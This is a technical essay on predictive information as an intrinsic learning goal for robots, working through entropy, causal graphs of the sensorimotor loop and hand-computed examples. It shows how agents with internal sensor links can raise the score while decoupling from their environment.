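# Why agents that maximise predictive information can decouple from their environment

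## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Predictive information measures how much the past of a signal helps in predicting its future. From 2008 onwards, the mathematician Nihat Ay and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig used it as a learning goal for robots. A robot with this goal has no set task and changes its behaviour to make its sensor readings more varied but also easier to predict from earlier ones. Sitting still produces too little variety, and moving at random makes the readings hard to predict, so a successful robot should have to discover regularities in how its body and surroundings behave.

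That expectation rests on the assumption that the readings come from the surroundings, but the goal is defined only in terms of the readings. An agent (a robot, or a mathematical model of one) that can write to its own sensors may be able to generate a varied and predictable stream without outside input. It would then score well while its sensors carried little or no information about the environment, which Ay calls decoupling.

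### Where the claim comes from

The explicit version of the claim is in a private message. In June 2014, a robot builder wrote a blog post about two diagrams from Ay's group that showed how an agent and its world affect each other. The builder's robot had a motor-current sensor to detect stalled wheels, but the current also spiked every time the motor started. An accelerometer for detecting bumps also shook whenever the motors started or stopped. The sensors were therefore partly measuring the robot's own actions, and one of the two diagrams seemed to have no place for this. The other had an arrow labelled "internal stimulation" from the actuators (the motors and other parts that act on the world) to the sensors.

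The builder asked Ay about the difference, and the blog quotes his reply. Ay wrote that when a system has such internal links and its goal is to maximise predictive information or a similar quantity, "it does it by decoupling from its environment", or in other words "it starts to dream". His group solved this by counting everything physical, including the agent's body, as part of the world, so that the motors can affect the sensors only through the world.

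The evidence for this claim is a few sentences from Ay, quoted second hand. Ay worked out much of the theory, so he is about as well placed as anyone to make the claim, but the quoted message contains no derivation and describes no experiment. It doesn't make clear whether he saw this happen in a simulated agent or reasoned it out. His wording is also probably too strong. He wrote that decoupling happens "whenever" the links are there, but an internal link that delivered only noise would give the agent no predictable stream to use in place of its environment.

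In print, Ay and his co-authors build the remedy into their models but give other reasons for it. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2010) lets the sensor state depend only on the current state of the world. It adds that the system may monitor its outputs only "through a sensor", to keep the controller's inputs distinct from its outputs. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) gives the more philosophical reason that the brain knows the world only through a closed loop of signals and cannot directly see the boundary between body and environment. *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop* (Ay and Zahedi, 2014) uses the same arrangement and goes on to describe robots that maximise predictive information, but does not warn about decoupling. *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021) still uses the arrangement,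 with only the world influencing the sensors. The group may well have published a version of Ay's remark somewhere, but none has been found, so the claim needs its own argument.

### Entropy and mutual information

The argument depends on exactly what the agent maximises, and stating that takes three quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory. The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a sensor reading X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

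H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Ay and Zahedi explain the formula through surprise. The term −log p(x) is large for an improbable value and zero for a certain one, and entropy is the average surprise. A touch sensor that reads 0 and 1 equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. If it reads 0 nine times out of ten the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and if it sticks at 0 the entropy is zero. For a sensor with n possible values the maximum is log₂ n, which the sensor reaches when all the values are equally likely. (Ay and Zahedi use natural logarithms, which make every figure smaller by a factor of about 0.69. The figures here are in bits.)

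Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

Suppose the touch sensor still reads 0 and 1 equally often overall, but each reading repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Seeing the current reading then reduces uncertainty about the next one from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

The difference between the two is the mutual information:

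I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the touch sensor, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either. It is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

Because mutual information is symmetric, it measures how strongly two variables are associated without identifying the cause. Ay and Zahedi list three possible sources of an association: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or both have a common cause. Mutual information can be the same in all three cases. For example, a value of 0.53 bits between successive touch readings could arise because the robot is still leaning against the same wall, or because a circuit inside the robot has copied the old value into the sensor.

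### Predictive information, in full and over one step

Full predictive information is the mutual information between the entire past of the sensor stream and its entire future:

PI = I(S_past ; S_future).

Predictive information is also called excess entropy and effective measure complexity, because researchers arrived at the same quantity more than once. Ay and Zahedi define it as the limit of the mutual information between a finite stretch of past readings and a finite stretch of future ones, as both stretches grow without bound. The limit always exists, though it can be infinite.

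No robot can sample an infinite past and future, so most of the robot studies use only two consecutive readings. This is one-step predictive information, I(S_t ; S_t+1). With S for the current reading and S′ for the next, it is

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S).

Martius, Der and Ay (2013) note in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* that the one-step version equals the full predictive information for a Markov process, where the current reading already contains everything in the past that bears on the future. Real sensor streams are rarely Markov. In general the one-step version is a lower bound, and Zahedi and colleagues concede that for a robot it will not come close to the full value.

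The one-step measure can miss all of the predictive information. If each reading of a touch sensor repeats the reading two steps earlier with probability 0.9, consecutive readings are independent and the one-step measure is zero. But the stream consists of two of the earlier sticky streams interleaved, so its full predictive information is twice 0.53, or about 1.06 bits. An agent that maximises the one-step measure would score zero for this structure. Martius and colleagues deal with this by defining the one-step formula as the quantity their robots are to increase, whatever its relation to the full predictive information.

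The two terms of the one-step formula pull against each other, which is easiest to see with a sensor that has four possible values.

| Sensor stream | H(S′) | H(S′\|S) | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always the same value | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| White noise: each value drawn at random, all four equally likely | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Cycle: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, … | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
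| Faulty cycle: one step in ten goes to one of the three wrong values at random | 2 bits | 0.63 bits | 1.37 bits |

The constant stream is perfectly predictable, but it has no predictive information because there is no uncertainty to remove. White noise has all the variety a four-valued sensor allows, but it has no predictive information either, because the current reading doesn't help predict the next. Chen and Prokopenko (2025) make the general point in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* that predictive information vanishes under both complete order and complete randomness. The cycle has full variety and each reading determines the next, so it reaches 2 bits, the most any stream of four values can score on the one-step measure. Errors in the cycle lower the agent's score even though they leave the variety unchanged.

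Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call the first term "diversity" and the second, with its minus sign, "compliance". Diversity means that the agent must produce every sensor state equally often. They interpret compliance as behaviour that fits the constraints of the body and the environment, because otherwise the next sensor reading would be unpredictable.

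Ay's remark applies to the second interpretation. Low conditional entropy shows only that the next sensor reading follows reliably from the current one. It amounts to compliance with the environment if the environment produces the readings. A disc with four coloured sectors, turning in front of a robot's camera, could produce the four-state cycle in the table. So could a counter inside the robot, wired to the sensor, and both would score 2 bits. Zahedi and colleagues point out that the one-step quantity can be calculated from the joint probabilities of consecutive readings alone. Two agents with the same joint probabilities therefore get the same score, however different the mechanisms behind them. Whether a learning agent would actually move from the disc to the counter depends on which policies its wiring makes available.

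### Why roboticists wanted such a goal

Despite this weakness, the goal appealed to the people who adopted it largely because it makes no reference to the outside world.

Zahedi and colleagues wanted a learning rule for the stage before a robot has any task. They compare this stage to infancy, when babies babble with their limbs and faces and learn what their bodies can do. Many existing rules worked only for a particular kind of neural network or a particular application. The group wanted a rule that made as few assumptions as possible about the robot's shape or surroundings, so that a system with no knowledge of itself or the world could still learn coordinated movement. Predictive information suits this well because it can be computed for any stream of readings from any sensor. Martius and colleagues report that their version works "from scratch", with everything inferred from the sensor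 values. The formula also applies beyond robots. Chen and Prokopenko use it on the Ising model, the physicists' standard model of a magnet, by treating the magnet as a loop of perception and action.

A second reason was that a robot with many joints can move in too many ways for random trial and error to work. Martius and colleagues expected that a robot could narrow the search by following the regularities of its own body and surroundings, and that a later stage of learning could combine the resulting movements into useful skills. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Ay, Der and Prokopenko describe the larger aim as an internal drive for innovation or curiosity, which might lead to open-ended development by the robot itself.

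The hope that such a drive would help with any task was only partly fulfilled. Zahedi, Martius and Ay added one-step predictive information to an ordinary task reward and concluded that this is not generally advisable. It greatly sped up learning on hard tasks but made final performance worse. In one of their tests, swinging up a pole on a cart and keeping it balanced, the two goals conflict because a balanced pole gives nearly constant readings, while high predictive information requires varied ones.

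The same paper has the clearest statement of what makes a drive internal. An internal reward may use only what is available inside the agent, namely its sensor readings, its motor commands and the state of its controller, whereas an external reward may use any fact about the world, such as how far the robot has travelled. This restriction frees the designer from having to specify anything about the world, but it also leaves the reward with no direct way to distinguish readings that the world caused from readings that the agent caused itself. Predictive information of the sensors is narrower still, since it leaves out the motor commands and the controller state.

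### Other things that "dreaming" can mean

Ay's phrase uses dreaming as a metaphor, but the word has other technical uses in related fields. Sleep research uses it literally. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (Hobson and Friston, 2012) proposes that during REM sleep, when most dreaming occurs, the brain runs its model of the world with sensory input suppressed, and that this prunes and improves the model for waking use.

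In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, "dreaming" can mean practising inside a learned simulation. In *Towards biologically plausible Dreaming and Planning in recurrent spiking networks*, Capone and Paolucci (2022) alternated real games of Pong with games simulated by a second network, so their agent needed fewer real games. When they stopped updating the second network from real play, the agent stopped improving.

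In both of these uses, the break from the world is temporary and helps with what comes after it. A decoupled agent in Ay's sense scores well on its goal without preparing for anything later, and it has no reason under that goal to reconnect with the environment.

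## The sensorimotor loop as a causal graph

Ay's remark is about systems with "internal links", which a causal graph can define exactly. Each node of the graph is a variable, and an arrow points from each variable to those it directly affects. No effect can come before its cause, so the arrows may never form a cycle. The world and the agent affect each other, which would form a cycle if each variable had only one node, so Ay and Zahedi give every variable a new node at each time step. The loop then unrolls into a chain, in which the world at one moment affects the agent and the agent affects the world at the next.

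Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, trace the sensorimotor loop to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who described an animal and its surroundings as a "function-circle" in which the animal responds to certain stimuli and its responses change the stimuli it meets next. The causal-graph version of the loop also predates Ay and Zahedi's chapter. Polani and Moller (2009), for example, used causal graphs in *Models of information processing in the sensorimotor loop* to study how an agent extracts information from its environment.

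### Four variables and four mechanisms

The graph has four variables at each time step t:

- W_t is the state of the world, meaning everything physical outside the controller, including the agent's own body.
- S_t is the sensor reading.
- C_t is the state of the controller, including anything it remembers.
- A_t is the command that the controller sends to the actuators.

S and A are signals, not hardware. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, give the example of a robot with a camera. S is the array of pixel values that reaches the controller, and A is a number that a motor circuit turns into a current. The camera and the motor belong to W.

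Each variable also has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for any given values of its direct causes.

| Mechanism | Probability rule | Can the agent change it by learning? |
|---|---|---|
| World update, α | α(w_t \| w_t−1, a_t−1) | No |
| Sensing, β | β(s_t \| w_t) | No |
| Controller update, φ | φ(c_t \| c_t−1, s_t) | Yes |
| Policy, π | π(a_t \| c_t) | Yes |

If μ is the probability of the starting values, the probability of a whole history is μ multiplied by all the mechanisms at every step:

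p(w₀, s₀, c₀, a₀, …, w_n, s_n, c_n, a_n) = μ(w₀, s₀, c₀, a₀) · ∏ α(w_t | w_t−1, a_t−1) · β(s_t | w_t) · φ(c_t | c_t−1, s_t) · π(a_t | c_t),

where the product runs from t = 1 to n.

Suppose a small robot is pressed against a wall and has just sent the command to reverse. Its wheels may slip, so it gets clear of the wall with probability 0.8. Once it is clear, its touch sensor reads 0 with probability 0.95. If the sensor reads 0, the controller switches from its "blocked" state to its "free" state with probability 0.9, and in the "free" state it always sends the command to drive forward. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.68.

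In a simulated robot, the physics engine roughly plays the role of α. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) describes A as the value that the controller passes to the engine before the next physics update. The graph assumes that the agent responds to a reading within the same time step. Zahedi and colleagues note in *Higher coordination with less control* that this matches most mobile robot simulators, which alternate between updating the world and running the controller, freezing one while the other runs.

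The agent's body and surroundings fix α and β. In an animal these would also change as the body develops, but *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* assumes that development has finished. An agent that learns to maximise predictive information therefore searches for a better φ and π. It can't give itself a new sensor or connection, but it can learn to ignore a connection it already has. If it learns a φ that gives the same result whatever the sensor reads, the arrow from S to C has no effect.

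### What the missing arrows guarantee

The only arrow into S_t comes from W_t. Given the state of the world, earlier commands and controller states make no further difference to the reading. A standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then sets a ceiling on one-step predictive information:

I(S_t ; S_t+1) ≤ I(W_t+1 ; S_t+1).

The left side is the agent's score, and the right side is the information that a reading carries about the current state of the world. An agent with this graph therefore cannot get a high one-step score from a sensor that is insensitive to the world. If the sticky touch sensor that scored 0.53 bits belongs to such an agent, it must carry at least 0.53 bits about the world.

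This guarantee holds, but W includes the agent's body, so a sensor that reported only the angle of the robot's elbow could satisfy the inequality without carrying any information about the room.

### Passive observer, open-loop controller and reactive controller

Ay and Zahedi derive three simpler agents by removing arrows from the general graph.

A passive observer, such as a fixed security camera, senses the world but cannot act on it, so the world update does not depend on the command: α(w_t | w_t−1, a_t−1) = α(w_t | w_t−1). The camera's sensor stream depends only on α and β, which the camera can't change, so learning would not alter the stream's predictive information.

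An open-loop controller acts on the world without sensing it. Its update does not depend on the sensor reading: φ(c_t | c_t−1, s_t) = φ(c_t | c_t−1). An old washing machine that runs on a timer works this way. Ay and Zahedi remove the arrow from S to C, and then the arrow from W to S, because nothing uses the reading. No chain of arrows then leads from the world to the controller, and they confirm that the transfer entropy from W to C, a measure of how much W helps to predict C, is zero.

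This is complete structural decoupling. From a given starting state, the controller would go through the same states with the same probabilities in any world. The break is in only one direction, though. The timer still fills and empties the drum, so its state carries information about the water level.

The general agent can turn itself into an open-loop controller, because φ is one of the two mechanisms it can change. Whether this would help its score depends on which variables the score uses. If the score uses only S, and the sensor still responds to the world, the readings depend on the world even when the controller ignores them. If the score also counts the controller's states, a controller that steps through 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, … scores the full 2 bits of the cycle described earlier without any sensor.

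A reactive controller has no memory. Its state depends only on the current sensor reading, so φ(c_t | c_t−1, s_t) = φ(c_t | s_t). Ay and Zahedi merge φ and π into a single policy π(a_t | s_t), which leaves sensing, policy and world update as the loop's three mechanisms. With a fixed policy, such a controller can't sustain a pattern by itself. If its commands didn't depend on the sensor reading, they would be independent draws from the same distribution, and a stream of such draws has no predictive information.

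Zahedi and colleagues note that a "memoryless" reactive agent has an implicit memory while it is still learning, because its past sensor readings have shaped its current policy.

### Arrows that bypass the world

In the reactive agent, every route from one time step to the next passes through W. This makes it a good starting point for testing whether adding a disputed arrow lets information travel from one measured value to the next without passing through W.

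**From action to sensor.** This is the arrow that one of the two diagrams from Ay's group labels "internal stimulation". The sensing mechanism becomes β(s_t | w_t, a_t−1), so a reading depends partly on the last command. Electrical interference from a motor cable in a sensor cable would have this effect if the model did not count the cables as part of W. The controller can now read the current value and send a command that helps to set the next one. In effect the sensor becomes a notepad that the agent can write on and read back, so even a reactive controller could sustain a pattern. The ceiling on the score also changes:

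I(S_t ; S_t+1) ≤ I(W_t+1, A_t ; S_t+1).

The right side can now be large even if the world contributes nothing to it. How much the commands can outweigh the world's contribution depends on β, which the agent cannot change.

An arrow **from controller to sensor** changes the sensing mechanism to β(s_t | w_t, c_t−1). A program that fed stored pictures into a robot's camera input would create this link. It can decouple the agent from its environment more completely than an arrow from action to sensor, because a command that writes to the sensor through that arrow also goes to the motors and may move the body. With a direct link from the controller, the robot could produce varied readings while standing still.

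**An arrow from action to controller** gives the controller a copy of its last command, which physiologists call an efference copy. The controller's update becomes φ(c_t | c_t−1, a_t−1, s_t), or φ(c_t | a_t−1, s_t) if it had no memory before. The only arrow into S still comes from W, so the ceiling on the sensor score doesn't change. But a controller that had no memory now has one, because its state affects the command and the command affects its next state. If the controller already had a memory and a deterministic policy, the arrow adds no information, because the controller could already work out its last command from its last state.

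The arrow from the controller to its own next state represents ordinary memory. The general graph already contains this arrow, and only the reactive agent lacks it. A robot with memory can run an internal clock and swing its arm in time with it. Its shoulder readings would then be very predictable, but only because the arm really moved. The clock still affects the sensor through W.

The results depend on where the agent computes its predictive information:

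| Arrow added to the reactive agent | Route past W if PI uses S only | Route past W if PI uses S and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Action to next sensor reading | Yes: S → C → A → next S | Yes |
| Controller to next sensor reading | Yes: S → C → next S | Yes |
| Action to next controller state | No | Yes: C → A → next C |
| Controller to its own next state | No | Yes: C → next C |

Memory alone is therefore enough to allow decoupling if the score includes controller states, but not if it uses only the sensors. A score that includes controller states is plausible, since Zahedi and colleagues let an internal reward use the controller state.

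A "yes" in the table means only that a route exists, though it may carry nothing but noise. An extra arrow inside the agent does not always create a route. For example, *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* adds an arrow directly from the sensors to the actuators, for reflex-like responses that need no processing in the controller. This arrow can affect the next sensor reading only through the world.

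### What the agent can find out about its own wiring

An agent with an internal link might be expected to notice it. Ay and Zahedi show that the agent can work out how its commands affect its readings from its own records alone, without running experiments. With s for the next reading, their formula is

p(s | do(a)) = Σ p(s | c, a) p(c),

where the sum runs over the controller states c, and do(a) means that someone sets the command to a by force instead of leaving it to the policy. The distinction matters because a robot tends to reverse when it is near a wall, and being near a wall also makes bumps more likely. Its raw records would make reversing look like a cause of bumps. The formula corrects for this by comparing different commands given in the same controller state. It requires that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

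W doesn't appear in the formula. The formula would still hold if an arrow were added from action to sensor, because the controller state would still account for everything that influenced the choice of command. The agent can therefore learn that its commands change its readings, but it can't tell from this calculation whether the effect travelled through the world or along a wire. Such estimates give a learning rule that relies on them no basis for favouring one route over the other.

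### Everything physical counts as the world

The designer has to separate the two routes because the agent can't be relied on to do it. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi and colleagues do this by defining W to include the body and letting the controller observe its own outputs only through a sensor.

They describe the arrow from action to memory inconsistently. They first list the previous action among the causes of the memory state, but then say they draw no such arrow because every input to the controller must be a sensor state. The second statement is more likely what they meant, since they give a reason for it and it fits the rest of the model. A robot built this way stores no copy of its last command, but it can measure how fast its wheels are turning.

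Under this definition, the motor-current spike that puzzled the robot builder is no longer an internal link. The command A goes to the motor, the motor draws a current, and the current changes the reading S. The motor and its current are physical, so the route is A → W → S, which the ordinary graph already contains. The same applies to interference between two cables. For hardware, the definition changes only how the modeller describes the robot. It has more effect on software, because programmers may not give the controller a private copy of its commands. The graph also excludes programs that write directly into the sensor reading.

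Much of W may never affect the agent, and Ay and Löhr ask which differences between world states can matter to it. One of their constructions starts with the differences that the sensor registers directly. It then adds any difference that, after some action, changes the probability of registering one already included, and repeats this step without limit. A locked door and an unlocked door may look identical, but pushing them leads to different sensor readings, so the difference counts. If the sensor responded in the same way to every world state, the construction would have no differences to start from, and no difference between worlds would matter to the agent.

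The construction doesn't distinguish the agent's body from its surroundings. If the modeller splits W into a body B and an environment E, some routes from command to reading run A → B → S and bypass E. A robot that waves its arm in empty air and reads its own joint angles uses such a route. Its sensor stream passes through the world as Ay and Zahedi define it, but may carry almost no information about the environment. It is therefore still unclear whether their definition prevents decoupling or only renames the route.

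## How an internal link raises predictive information without the world

An internal link lets information reach an agent's sensor without passing through the world, but an agent that maximises predictive information will use the link only if doing so raises that quantity. Two examples, simple enough to work through by hand with standard information theory, show when this happens. Neither comes from Ay's group. The first is a robot that can either move until its sensor reads a certain value or write that value directly into the sensor. The second is a sensor with a link that feeds each reading into the next.

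### Turning the robot or writing to the sensor

A hypothetical robot stands in a square room whose four walls have different colours. Its only sensor reports the colour in front of it as a value from 1 to 4, and its controller is reactive. The robot has four "turn" commands, one for each wall. One time in ten, something knocks the robot as it turns and leaves it facing a random wall, possibly the intended one. The robot also has four "write" commands, which use an internal link from action to sensor to set the next reading to 1, 2, 3 or 4, whichever wall the robot is facing. The write commands never fail.

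The robot's policy is always to command the next value in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on. If it uses only turn commands, the commanded value arrives with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.925, and each of the other three values arrives with probability 0.025. All four values come up equally often, so H(S′) is 2 bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the current reading is

H(S′|S) = −0.925 log₂ 0.925 − 3 × 0.025 log₂ 0.025 ≈ 0.50 bits,

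which gives a one-step score of 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 bits. (The faulty cycle described earlier scored only 1.37 bits because every one of its errors produced a wrong value, whereas a quarter of the knocks here do no harm.)

If the robot uses only write commands, each reading fully determines the next. The score is then 2 bits, the maximum for a four-valued sensor. The robot can also choose at random between the two kinds of command at each step.

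| Share of write commands | Chance that the commanded value arrives | H(S′\|S) | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.5% | 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 25% | 94.4% | 0.40 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 50% | 96.3% | 0.29 bits | 1.71 bits |
| 75% | 98.1% | 0.16 bits | 1.84 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |

The score rises throughout the shift, so a robot that improves its policy in small steps meets no dip that might stop it. The score also rises faster towards the end, gaining about 0.10 bits in the first quarter of the shift and about 0.16 in the last.

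The robot gives up its contact with the room in exchange for these gains. The knocks are the only part of the stream that the robot didn't bring about itself, so they are the only news its sensor delivers. The score treats that news as a loss. In general,

H(S′) = I(S;S′) + H(S′|S),

and H(S′) can't exceed 2 bits for this sensor. Predictable content and new content therefore share a budget of 2 bits per reading. A robot that scores 1.50 bits has room for at most 0.50 bits of anything new, and a robot that scores 2 bits has room for none.

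A robot that reaches 2 bits by turning in a room where nothing ever knocks it also gets no new information from its readings, because it could have predicted all of them. But its stream would change if the room did, for example if someone repainted a wall, whereas the writing robot's would not.

### Whether a learning robot would get there

A policy may have the highest score without a learning robot ever finding it. The learning rule that Zahedi and colleagues gave their simulated robots is simple enough to check for the robot in the coloured room. For each reading s, the rule assigns every command a the value

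F(s, a) = p(s) Σ δ(s′|s, a) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next readings. The term δ(s′|s, a) is the robot's own estimate, obtained by counting, of how often s′ follows when it gives command a at reading s. The rule then makes commands with an above-average value more likely. The logarithm is positive for readings that already tend to follow s and negative for readings that seldom do, so the rule strengthens whatever regularity the stream already has.

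Suppose the robot has learned the cycle with turn commands and very occasionally tries the matching write command. The logarithm is log₂(0.925/0.25), or about 1.89, for the expected next reading and log₂(0.025/0.25), or about −3.32, for each of the others. The factor p(s) is the same for every command at a given reading, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Without it, the turn command has a value of

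0.925 × 1.89 − 0.075 × 3.32 ≈ 1.50,

and the write command, which always produces the expected reading, has a value of 1.89. The rule therefore shifts probability from turning to writing. The two values change as this happens, but writing stays ahead until the robot no longer turns at all.

Zahedi and colleagues never gave their robots write commands, so this calculation is an untested prediction about their rule. The robot could also stay coupled to its environment in two ways. First, the rule multiplies every change by the command's current probability, so a command with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. This would not happen in their set-up, where all commands start out equally likely. Second, learning can settle on an inferior policy. When one controller ran both wheels of a single robot, it reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 4, although a better policy was available. Zahedi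 and colleagues tried several learning rates and concluded that the rate was not the cause. A robot could get stuck in the same way on a policy of turning, at least for a while.

### A link that feeds readings back

Many sensors give continuous values, such as a temperature or a speed. Suppose that a link returns a fraction a of each reading to the sensor, where the environment adds a new input:

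S_t+1 = a · S_t + N_t.

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and N_t is Gaussian noise that the environment generates anew at each step. Combining a deterministic function with Gaussian noise is a common simplification. According to Zahedi and colleagues, the learning rule in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008) relies on a model of the same general form.

The one-step score follows from the variances. Once the stream has settled down, each reading has the same variance σ² as the one before. The fed-back part contributes a²σ² of this, so the new input must contribute the remaining (1 − a²)σ². A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v). The score is therefore

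I(S_t ; S_t+1) = ½ log₂(2πe·σ²) − ½ log₂(2πe·(1 − a²)σ²) = −½ log₂(1 − a²).

The quantity 1 − a² is the share of the variance that has newly arrived from outside, and the score depends on nothing else.

| Link strength a | Share of variance newly arrived | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.20 bits |
| 0.99 | 2% | 2.83 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 4.48 bits |

Each halving of the share of new input adds half a bit of predictive information. This gain has no upper limit because a continuous reading isn't restricted to a fixed number of values. An agent that can adjust *a* scores higher as it brings *a* closer to 1, while new input makes up less and less of what it senses.

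It would be too strong to call this dreaming, though. Written out in full, the reading is

S_t = N_t−1 + a·N_t−2 + a²·N_t−3 + …,

and every term in it once came from the environment. The sensor stream is a fading record of past input. At a = 0.9, roughly half of the variance comes from input more than three steps old, and at a = 0.99 from input more than 34 steps old. An agent with perfectly precise readings could even recover each input by subtracting a·S_t from S_t+1. With a coarse sensor, much of the new input would disappear in the rounding.

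An agent with this kind of link also needs input from the environment. If that input stopped, the readings would shrink towards zero, and a constant reading has no predictive information. Turning the input down wouldn't change the score, because the readings would shrink in proportion and 1 − a² would stay the same. The agent can raise its score only by retaining old input for longer. The robot in the coloured room, by contrast, needs no input, because its cycle of write commands supplies both the variety and the predictability.

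### When decoupling pays

In both examples, the agent must be able to change how much of its sensor stream comes from the internal link. The robot in the coloured room does this by choosing write commands more often. In the feedback example, the agent must be able to adjust a. If the wiring fixed a at 0.9, there would be nothing to learn. Real cases may lie somewhere in between. The robot whose builder wrote to Ay could not rewire its accelerometer, but it could generate more of its own signal by starting and stopping its motors more often.

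The link must also be more reliable than the route through the world. Suppose a write command fails one time in five and leaves a random value in the sensor. A robot that used only write commands would then score 1.15 bits, compared with 1.50 for turning, so the same learning rule would lead it back to the room. An agent that maximises predictive information moves towards whichever source it can predict best, which is sometimes the world.

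Simulations show that a regular world can strongly influence an agent without an internal link. *Information-driven self-organization* (2011) studied a two-dimensional system designed to mimic a body with a hidden tendency to oscillate, as a walking body might have. Maximising predictive information led the system to find this oscillation and amplify it, which Martius and colleagues describe as the controller going into resonance with the world. If such an agent also had an internal link, the link would compete with an oscillation that is already very predictable. But the oscillation could belong entirely to the agent's body, so this result doesn't show that the agent would stay coupled to its environment.

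An agent could gain more predictive information from an internal link when its surroundings are less predictable. In the experiments of Zahedi and colleagues, a single robot with a separate controller for each wheel reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits per controller, so a perfect internal link could have added at most 0.20 bits. When three such robots were joined in a chain, each wheel's speed also depended on what the other robots were doing, and the controllers averaged only 0.80 bits. A link could then have added up to 1.20 bits, so the incentive to decouple would have been stronger in the chain.

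A link can also produce sensor values that the world does not. If two of the room's walls were the same colour, the sensor would never show the fourth value. Even if no one ever knocked the robot, it could then score at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, by turning, but it could still score 2 bits by writing to its sensor. Here the link raises predictive information by raising H(S′), whereas in the original room it did so by lowering H(S′|S).

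For one-step predictive information and a perfect link, the result holds for a sensor with any number of values n. An agent that uses the link to write these values in a cycle scores log₂ n bits, the maximum for any policy. An agent that acts through the world can match this only if the world is perfectly predictable and lets every reading occur equally often. Decoupling is therefore always among the best policies, and even in such a regular world the agent scores no higher by staying coupled.

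### The limit set by the agent's own memory

The full predictive information has a different ceiling. Suppose a controller has M possible states and writes its own readings through a direct link while ignoring the world. Its current state is the only thing that it carries from the past into the future. Whatever its past readings reveal about its future ones must therefore pass through that state, and the data-processing inequality gives

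PI ≤ I(state ; future readings) ≤ H(state) ≤ log₂ M.

A closed controller with 16 states can have at most 4 bits of predictive information, however long it runs.

This argument is standard. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) proves the same kind of bound in an appendix, and *Computational Mechanics* states it as a theorem. Both apply it to "causal states", which are groups of past sequences that lead to the same prediction of the future. The entropy of these groups is called statistical complexity, and predictive information can't exceed it.

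Counting a closed controller's own states gives a better bound on its predictive information than counting the causal states of its output. Löhr and Ay (2012), in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, point out that the tighter bound comes from the smallest machine able to produce the stream. The difference can be extreme, as Löhr (2010) shows in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures* with a machine that has only two states, 0 and 1. It usually outputs the number of its current state and stays there. Now and then it outputs the other number and moves to either state with equal probability. An observer who sees only the outputs has to keep revising an estimate of the hidden state, and almost every history leads to a different estimate. The stream therefore has uncountably many causal states and infinite statistical complexity,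 but its predictive information can't exceed 1 bit, because two states can't carry more than that from the past into the future.

*Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* (2011) uses Löhr's term "generative complexity" for the smallest state entropy of any model that can produce a given stream. Generative complexity is also an upper limit on predictive information.

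A world with its own memory raises the limit on predictive information. Suppose the robot's surroundings contain five doors that stay open or shut until the robot moves them. The doors' 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements and the controller's 16 states make 512 combined states, which raises the limit from 4 bits to log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The robot reaches the higher limit only if its readings reveal the arrangement of the doors and the doors behave predictably.

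In principle, the world could add any amount of predictive information. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (2012) gives examples of streams that use finitely many symbols but have infinite predictive information, and notes that a process with finitely many hidden states cannot produce one. A world with infinitely many states could therefore provide more than any finite controller could generate alone.

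### Why the one-step measure removes this incentive

Whether the agent has a reason to use the world's memory depends on how many readings its measure includes. Suppose the robot's four-valued sensor consists of two binary channels, one of which detects whether a single door is open. People open and shut this door, and it stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The door channel then has the same statistics as the sticky touch sensor described earlier, and its predictive information is 0.53 bits. The robot can write to both channels, and its controller has 16 states.

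The robot scores higher on the one-step measure if it overwrites the door channel. If it keeps that channel open and alternates the other between 0 and 1, it scores 1 + 0.53 = 1.53 bits. If it writes to both channels and cycles through their four combinations, it scores 2 bits.

Under the full measure, the robot should keep the door channel. If the robot ignores the door, its controller's memory limits it to 4 bits of predictive information, whether it writes to one channel or both. It can reach 4 bits with one channel by repeating a 16-step sequence of 0s and 1s in which any four digits in a row identify the place in the sequence. The door channel then adds its 0.53 bits, for a total of 4.53.

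Under the one-step measure, signals from the door and the controller share the sensor's limited capacity, so more of one leaves less room for the other. The full measure removes this trade-off, because the controller's memory limits how much predictability it can create. But not every kind of contact with the world raises the full measure. If the people outside set the door by tossing a coin at every step, its state would add nothing to the full measure either.

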